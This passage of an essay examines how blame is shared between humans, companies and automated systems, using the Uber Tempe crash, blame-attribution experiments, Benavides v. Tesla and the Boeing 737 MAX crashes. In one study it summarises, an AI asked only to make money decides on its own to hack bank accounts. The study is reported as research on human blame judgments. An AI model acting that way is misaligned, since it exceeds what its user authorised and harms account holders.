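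Landsberg also thought automation complacency explained the driver's behaviour, because she had driven the route 73 times without a crash. People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. That is a good excuse for a driver whose mind wanders after half an hour, but a weaker one for someone who started a television show before setting off. Even by her lawyers' account, she was reading messages when she should have been watching the road, although Uber would then bear more responsibility because the messages came through its own program.

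Complacency makes Uber's conduct worse because the company could predict it. If a pool owner dismisses one of two lifeguards and never checks on the other, and a child drowns while that lifeguard is reading a novel, both the owner and the lifeguard are at fault. Vasquez likewise remains responsible despite Uber's poor supervision, and her distraction doesn't excuse the company's decision to leave her alone.

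So Elish's idea only partly fits this crash. People were right to blame Vasquez, but wrong to treat her guilt as settling the matter, which spared Uber a closer look at its own part. The idea would fit much better if she had been recording an event on the tablet, as her job required, when Herzberg stepped into the road. Uber also bore some of the consequences. It paid the family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and was the subject of a damaging public report, but only Vasquez was criminally punished.

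### Experiments on whom people blame

Elish studied individual accidents, which can't show whether people generally blame the human too readily. Experiments can compare cases that differ in only one respect. In an early example, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a second driver killed a pedestrian. The second driver could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

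When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. In other cases both drivers made mistakes, as in Tempe, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When a human and a machine shared control in these cases, participants put less blame on the machine. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might react too mildly to faults in automated cars, and suggested that federal law might have to set the standards instead.

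Later research on driving hasn't always produced the same result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies of autonomous vehicles, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed humans less than the systems. The result probably depends on what each party does in the story and how independent the machine seems.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared a human working with an AI to a human working with another human. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't reveal which member had caused it. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale, either imagining themselves in the job or judging somebody else.

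| Study | Participants | Whom they judged | Human's rating beside an AI | Human's rating beside a human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in all | Another person | 66 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | (same study) | Another person | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in all | Another person | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
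| 4 | (same study) | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People held even themselves more responsible, though they could easily have blamed the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a human colleague. They found no support for two other explanations, that people felt threatened by the AI or thought it lacked a mind.

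Nyilasy and colleagues released their data but didn't preregister their four studies, meaning that they didn't publicly commit to their analyses beforehand. All four studies used imagined office mistakes at a bank, and no participant faced dismissal or prosecution, so someone who accepts half the responsibility on a questionnaire might accept less in court.

Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's independence directly. In their stories, a user wants money and an AI hacks into bank accounts to get it. They recruited participants online in Britain and the United States and asked them to rate the user and the AI separately, so the two scores didn't have to add up to 100. In the first study, of 50 people, the user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI decided on its own to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45.

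In the next study, with about 160 people, blame depended on who had chosen the crime. When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed him far more than the AI (87 to 47). When he asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, they blamed the AI more (74 to 50). Giving the AI the further independence to choose the goal made little difference (73 to 49).

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Another study added the AI's developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and reduced the user's share, but not the AI's. These results all come from stories about a deliberate crime, so they may not carry over to a distracted driver.

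In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had about 1,300 American adults act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants learned that an AI had also missed it, others that an AI had found it, and a control group heard nothing about AI.

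When the AI had found the brain bleed, 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56% in the control group. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 65%. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than the control group was. Participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case before reaching a verdict.

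It can be fair to judge the radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct warning, but this is less fair if the AI often raises false alarms, as with the cyclist's warning display. A jury that hears only about the one correct warning will overestimate how careless he was.

These experiments suggest that people often blame humans more than machines. They are weaker evidence that people blame humans too much, because showing that requires a standard for how much blame the human deserves, and none of the four papers provides one. Blaming the machine less isn't necessarily a mistake, since a machine that isn't a moral agent deserves no blame. The bank studies come closest to showing excessive blame, because the human's rating rose by 7 to 14 points when only the teammate changed, though someone could argue that a person working with an AI has a greater duty to check its work.

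In the ratings, people blamed the user less when they also considered the developer, and this effect may matter most in cases like the one in Tempe. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury heard her case, but a jury that saw only the video of her looking down might have judged her more harshly than one that also heard about the missing colleague, the disabled brakes and the 18 other drivers.

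## Benavides v. Tesla and the division of fault by percentage

No court ever compared the driver's fault with Uber's in the Tempe crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault by percentage between a driver and Tesla in a civil case.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

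McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would otherwise have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). At 62 mph, a car takes 11 seconds to travel 1,000 feet.

### What Autopilot did and what Tesla said about it

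Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a safe distance from the car ahead, with steering that kept the car in its lane. The Model S also had collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, meaning that the driver, in this case McGee, must watch the road and respond to hazards throughout.

According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The software still let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road where pedestrians often walked. The software limited the cruise control to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator to go faster, and the car kept steering. Its sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car never braked or sounded an alarm about them, and Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact with only a visual alert.

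Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings to hold the wheel got a "strikeout", which locked them out of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the final drive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use.

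Tesla's publicity made much bolder claims than its manual. A commercial released before McGee bought the car said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car's radar would detect any large, dense object, even an alien spaceship, and brake for it. He thought this probably worked better with Autopilot on. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk's statements, although he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel.

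McGee knew that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs. He also testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, and the second is close to what Musk had promised.

### The two cases at trial

McGee settled with the claimants (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*), so Tesla was the only defendant. Federal regulators don't approve car designs before sale, and Tesla had no equivalent of the defence that protects makers of approved defibrillators.

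In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims of defective design and inadequate warning to go to a jury but dismissed those of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

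Misleading marketing was therefore not a separate ground of liability at trial, but it was relevant to whether the design was defective. Under one of Florida's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising helps form those expectations. The claimants didn't have to show that McGee himself had heard Musk. In his closing argument, their lawyer said the very name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The other test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

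The claimants alleged three design defects. Tesla (2025) restated its answers in a motion after the trial.

| Alleged defect | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for | More than 70 models offered driver assistance, and only one, a Cadillac with hands-free steering, restricted it to mapped roads |
| It checked for hands on the wheel, not eyes on the road | Only four cars used a camera to watch the driver, and McGee had a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
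| The car didn't warn of the Tahoe or brake for it | Systems of the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and wider braking would have caused false alarms |

Tesla's answer about braking is fairly strong. Tesla told the jury that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and it says the claimants never tried to name one. But this doesn't address the other two allegations, which concern why McGee felt able to look away. His hand on the wheel helps the claimants as much as it helps Tesla, because it shows that a driver could satisfy the monitoring system while searching the floor for his phone.

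Compliance with industry practice is a weaker defence than Tesla suggests. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers' attention better. It sent the recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers, and Tesla didn't respond. Tesla argues that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, later rejected them. NHTSA itself later concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading, but this was years after the Benavides crash.

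Causation was the harder question. Tesla argued that McGee would have crashed in any car, since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and looking at the floor. Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants, thought he had grown complacent because he relied on the car to make up for his inattention. She conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot and that she had no scientific study showing that its name confused drivers. But she thought that changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. This is the claimants' best evidence on causation, because it depends on his record of strikeouts rather than on guesses about his state of mind.

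The warning claim seems weaker. Bloom allowed it partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a touchscreen manual, but McGee never read the manual, and Tesla says he didn't read the printed manuals for his other cars. Tesla also counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. Bloom's order records an alert 66 seconds before the crash and no others until Autopilot shut off. If both accounts are right, nearly all the warnings came more than a minute before the impact, and none was about the Tahoe.

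### The verdict in dollars

The jury of eight found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility among those who contributed to a harm and adjusts what each owes. The rule can also reduce a careless claimant's award, but the jury assigned no fault to Benavides Leon or Angulo.

Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. The judgment lists Tesla's share for each person, and dividing that share by 0.33 gives the full amount.

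| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Leon (parent) | $35,000,000 | $11,550,000 |
| Benavides (parent) | $24,000,000 | $7,920,000 |
| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
| All compensatory damages | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages | | $200,000,000 |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242,570,000 |

McGee's 67% share is $86.43 million. He wasn't a defendant, so the judgment doesn't require him to pay it (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). In some American states, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one defendant, but Tesla owes only its own share. If McGee's settlement was less than his share, the victims bear the difference unless the punitive damages cover it.

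### Punishing the party with the smaller share

Compensatory damages are meant to make up for a loss. Punitive damages express a judgment that the defendant deserves punishment for its conduct, and are meant to deter similar conduct by the defendant and others. To win punitive damages in Florida, a claimant must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. Hanson Bridgett quotes the jury's instructions, which defined gross negligence as a conscious disregard for the life, safety or rights of others. Jurors were also instructed to consider Tesla's finances but not to ruin the company. The punitive award was about 0.02% of Tesla's estimated value of a trillion dollars.

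WLF (2026), a legal group that supports business, argues that Tesla shouldn't pay punitive damages because the driver was mainly at fault and Tesla followed industry standards. The point about the driver is unconvincing because punishment depends on how badly the defendant behaved, not on how its contribution compares with someone else's. McGee's recklessness doesn't make Tesla's treatment of his 23 strikeouts any better or worse. The jury also couldn't have punished McGee, since nobody was suing him.

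The point about industry standards has much better support. In another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, a Florida appeal court ruled in 2025 that a dead driver's family could not ask for punitive damages. It held that Autopilot was state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts must follow Florida law in a case like Benavides. Bloom distinguished Banner because she saw no sign that the court there had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them, but Tesla maintains that the Banner family had offered much the same evidence.

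The fault percentages may also limit punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, and the punitive award stands. If it is based only on Tesla's share, it is $127.71 million, and Tesla's total bill would fall to $170.28 million. Tesla defends the second reading with the example of a company that is 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss. Under the first reading, that company would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. The two sides also agreed before trial to limit punitive damages, but they disagree about which compensatory figure the agreement refers to.

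Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That would bring the total to $85.14 million.

### The appeal

Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial (Electrek, 2026). Four weeks after the verdict, the company asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

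Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

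The warning about innovation has some merit because, as Scalia said of medical devices, a jury doesn't see the people the product helped. But two of the three alleged defects were failures to limit Autopilot's use, and a company can add limits without giving up the technology. Tesla answers that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have made it less useful and reduced the data Tesla collects to improve it. The argument about data is awkward because the people on those roads hadn't agreed to take part in Tesla's research.

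### Other cases against Tesla

Tesla had won earlier trials, including the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. A jury may well be more willing to find a defect when the injured person did nothing wrong. But that can't fully explain the different verdict, because injured passengers were among the claimants in the earlier trial.

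How hard the driver presses the accelerator may matter in later cases. McGee never pressed it more than 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on to some degree. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the driver pressed the accelerator fully and overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The theories used against Tesla in Benavides would be much harder to apply to that crash.

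Buyers are also suing Tesla over the marketing itself, alleging that it made false promises about "self-driving" cars. Tesla has asked an appeal court to decertify their class actions, arguing that nothing proves every buyer saw the statement at issue (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). Whether a particular person saw the statement matters more in such a case than under the consumer-expectation test in Benavides.

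### What the percentages settle

Dividing fault let the jury hold Tesla liable without excusing McGee. If jurors had had to blame only one party, they would probably have chosen him, and Tesla would have paid nothing.

Tesla's 33% share of fault does not measure its moral blame, because such shares must add up to 100% and moral blame need not. If two people push a third off a cliff, each can be fully to blame for the death. The jury also had to compare a driver's carelessness with a product's defect. No common scale exists for that comparison, yet each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation.

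Readers also can't tell from the number what Tesla did wrong. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that jurors accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. Tesla complains that nobody can tell which theory the jurors relied on. An engineer trying to prevent another crash would learn more from an investigative report like the NTSB's on Tempe.

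Any division of fault also depends on what evidence the jury sees, and the manufacturer holds much of it. The claimants accused Tesla of hiding or deleting data from McGee's car. Tesla replied that the claimants' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data survived, and that Bloom had found no bad faith. Bloom later ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants' lawyers cite it as a sign that Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. After the trial, Cummings told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She wasn't on the jury, but if she is right, the jury awarded part of the $200 million to punish Tesla for something that couldn't have caused the crash.

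In another case, a Florida family whose 19-year-old daughter died in a Tesla has asked a judge to end the case in its favour, alleging that the company repeatedly withheld records of impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Such a penalty would give makers a strong reason to hand over their records. In Benavides, without the record of the 23 strikeouts, the jury would have known much less about what Tesla could have done to stop McGee.

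## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the role of the regulator

New aircraft models, unlike cars, need federal approval in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

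Much of what the public knows about the aircraft's design and approval comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so the report's conclusions about blame deserve some caution. However, it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and test records.

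### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. In some manoeuvres this tended to lift the nose, which can make the wings lose lift, known as a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS brought the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

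MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the following happened:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about nine seconds, by up to 2.5 degrees.
2. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

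This could continue indefinitely. To stop it permanently, the pilots had to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, then adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

The first version of MCAS moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a second instrument also showed that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard. In March 2016 two senior managers of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a much stronger version that also worked at low speed and no longer depended on the second instrument.

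Within hours of approving the MCAS redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request, but Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

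### What the crews faced

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled until a third, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had used the switches.

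The crew that took over the aircraft the next morning therefore didn't know what had solved the problem. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time, but he then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. They treated Boeing's decisions as the start of the chain of events but thought the crash wouldn't have happened without the other factors, which included a badly calibrated sensor and an incomplete log. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also found that MCAS relied too much on a single sensor.

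After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved on its own. The Ethiopian pilots did so, but their engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated for the fourth and last time.

Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The American NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, thought they had neglected the crew's performance. When the investigators left the NTSB's comments out of the final report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, also said that investigators should have explored why the crew didn't take effective action (AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over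 Pilot Error*).

The NTSB's objection is reasonable, because reducing power would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it isn't a strong defence of Boeing. Three of the four pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, so inexperience can't explain both crashes. The earlier Lion Air flight shows a crew could survive the fault, but that crew had a third pilot who could watch the instruments while the others struggled with the controls.

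### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. American law lets it delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, whom Boeing calls authorised representatives. Boeing still pays them while they decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs meet the agency's rules. This is practical because the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that built it. But the representatives may have to tell the FAA something that will delay their employer's product.

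The House committee found several occasions when representatives knew about problems and apparently didn't tell the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A representative agreed.
- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations and what a faulty sensor would do. Boeing didn't properly address these concerns.
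- Four representatives knew that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator. He had described the result as "catastrophic".

Some of this complied with the FAA's rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it.

The FAA had failings of its own. Its offices didn't share what they knew about MCAS, and its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In a draft survey of its safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. Using more FAA engineers would not have been enough on its own, because even independent engineers need to know which questions to ask, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor change.

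### The four-second assumption

Aircraft designers classify each possible failure by how bad its effects would be. The classification determines how reliable the system has to be.

| Class of failure | How rare it must be |
|---|---|
| Major | Less than once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Less than once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

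The effects of an unwanted MCAS movement depend partly on the pilots' response. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. Boeing assumed the quick response and classified the failure as major in normal flight, which allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

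Boeing's assessment acknowledged that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. If Boeing had planned for such a slow response, the rules would have required a design that could withstand the failure of any single sensor. Boeing relied on its assumption that pilots would respond faster instead of using a second sensor. The 2012 result came from one pilot and an earlier version of MCAS, so it didn't prove that most crews would respond too slowly. But Boeing had good reason to test more crews, especially after making MCAS stronger.

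The NTSB found in 2019 that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond, it did not simulate the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. An engineer can fairly assume that a pilot will correct a steady push on the controls, but that assumption is much less safe when the pilot is also hearing a stall warning, comparing two speed displays and trying to find the right checklist.

The Lion Air pilots had the cutout switches, but nobody had told them about the software they needed to switch off, so they could not fully oversee it. Most MAX aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, although the alert was part of the approved design. Boeing knew this and kept delivering the planes.

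Boeing says the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once in response to a false reading, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. As with the Therac-25, the manufacturer could have built in such protections before anyone died.

### The criminal case against Boeing

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. Companies are therefore easier to convict than under the English rules, but prosecutors usually still need to identify an employee who had the necessary state of mind.

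In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it announced a deferred prosecution agreement, which put the charge on hold while Boeing made payments, admitted the facts and reformed itself. If Boeing kept its promises for three years, the department would drop the charge.

Supporters of deferred prosecution agreements often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction in 2002. Thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. A conviction could also have endangered Boeing's government contracts, though the government could have waived that consequence for a major military supplier.

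The 2021 agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots, who had dealt with the FAA over training. It said the misconduct wasn't pervasive and that senior management hadn't facilitated it. Prosecutors charged one of the two, Mark Forkner. After MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, he had told his colleague in a 2016 message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

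Forkner was the only individual prosecuted. He hadn't designed MCAS or chosen the single sensor, so he resembles the operators who serve as moral crumple zones, although he worked in an office rather than at the controls. His acquittal doesn't prove he was innocent, but it was awkward for prosecutors because the company had admitted a fraud committed largely through him.

Families of the dead challenged the agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the families were legally crime victims, since honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that could have prevented the crashes. He also found that the Justice Department had violated their rights. According to ch-aviation, he attributed this to a legal error rather than bad faith and left the agreement in place. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal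 appeals court for Texas, called the families' request for a remedy "premature" (Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

Two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, which Boeing disputed. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, which offered the best chance of convicting the company, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected that it gave the court too little say over an outside monitor and required prosecutors to consider diversity when choosing one. Many families had also opposed the plea as too lenient.

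In May 2025, after a change of administration, prosecutors stopped asking for a guilty plea and proposed to drop the charge in return for a second set of payments. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the amounts.

| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
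| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own safety, quality and compliance programmes | None | $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

In 2021, airlines received more than three times as much as the families. The 2025 payment to families is about $1.28 million per death. About 40% of the 2025 total is for Boeing to spend on itself. The first fine matched prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so it did not depend on the number of deaths.

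O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to block it merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in March 2026. Cassell complained that the court had first told the families they were too early and now said they were too late. The families asked the full court to review the ruling (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May, saying it had no jurisdiction, which left the Supreme Court as the only court that could still revive the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

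### Damages without a trial about fault

FAA certification doesn't protect aircraft makers from lawsuits over design the way premarket approval protects defibrillator makers. Boeing settled nearly all the families' claims, usually on confidential terms. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, and they gave up any claim to punitive damages.

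Later juries therefore had to decide only how much to award. A Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to a widower in November 2025. In May 2026 another awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. Boeing's lawyer told jurors in that case that the company's "only disagreement" with her family was over the amount, according to TAG24's *Boeing 737 MAX victim's family awarded tens of millions in damages*. In August a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an Irish-born UN employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Newsbeast's *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια* reported that this left two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash and none over the Lion Air crash.

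The three verdicts awarded families an average of about $36 million per death, much more than the criminal settlement alone would suggest. But because of Boeing's concession, the juries never had to determine who at the company had known what.

In May 2026, a Seattle jury found for Boeing in a $250 million lawsuit brought by the Polish airline LOT (Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026)). LOT had alleged that Boeing's false statements about the MAX cost it business while the aircraft was grounded. The case concerned an airline's losses, not whether Boeing had deceived the FAA, so the verdict doesn't contradict Boeing's earlier admissions.

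Boeing's leaders lost relatively little. The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in 2019, and he later paid $1 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that he had misled investors after the crashes, without admitting wrongdoing. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle a lawsuit that shareholders had brought against the directors over the crashes.

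### What the FAA and its officials bore

Prosecutors criminally charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, which treated the agency as the victim. The officials who approved the manual indeed hadn't learned of the redesign, but the House committee also held the agency responsible for asking too few questions. The charge gave prosecutors no reason to examine this failing, and a defence lawyer could have used it to argue that the FAA was to blame for its own misunderstanding.

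The FAA's decisions after the first crash are harder to excuse, because by then it knew about MCAS. Its analysts estimated that without a software fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. An agency can reasonably allow a short period for repairs if the immediate risk is low, but the FAA's calculation again depended on pilots stopping the software.

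Prosecutors charged no FAA official, and the agency has much the same protection from lawsuits as the medical regulator. In a 1984 case about a fire on a Boeing 707, the Supreme Court held that people can't sue the government over how thoroughly the FAA chooses to check a manufacturer's work. The agency did give at least a partial explanation in 2019, when its acting head, Dan Elwell, acknowledged to Congress that MCAS should have been designated safety-critical.

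In December 2020 Congress responded with a law that changed the FAA's powers and duties. It required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and prohibited them from interfering with their authorised representatives. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a tiny sum for a company of its size, for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. Such interference had evidently continued after the reform.

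### Spread too thin, or settled for money

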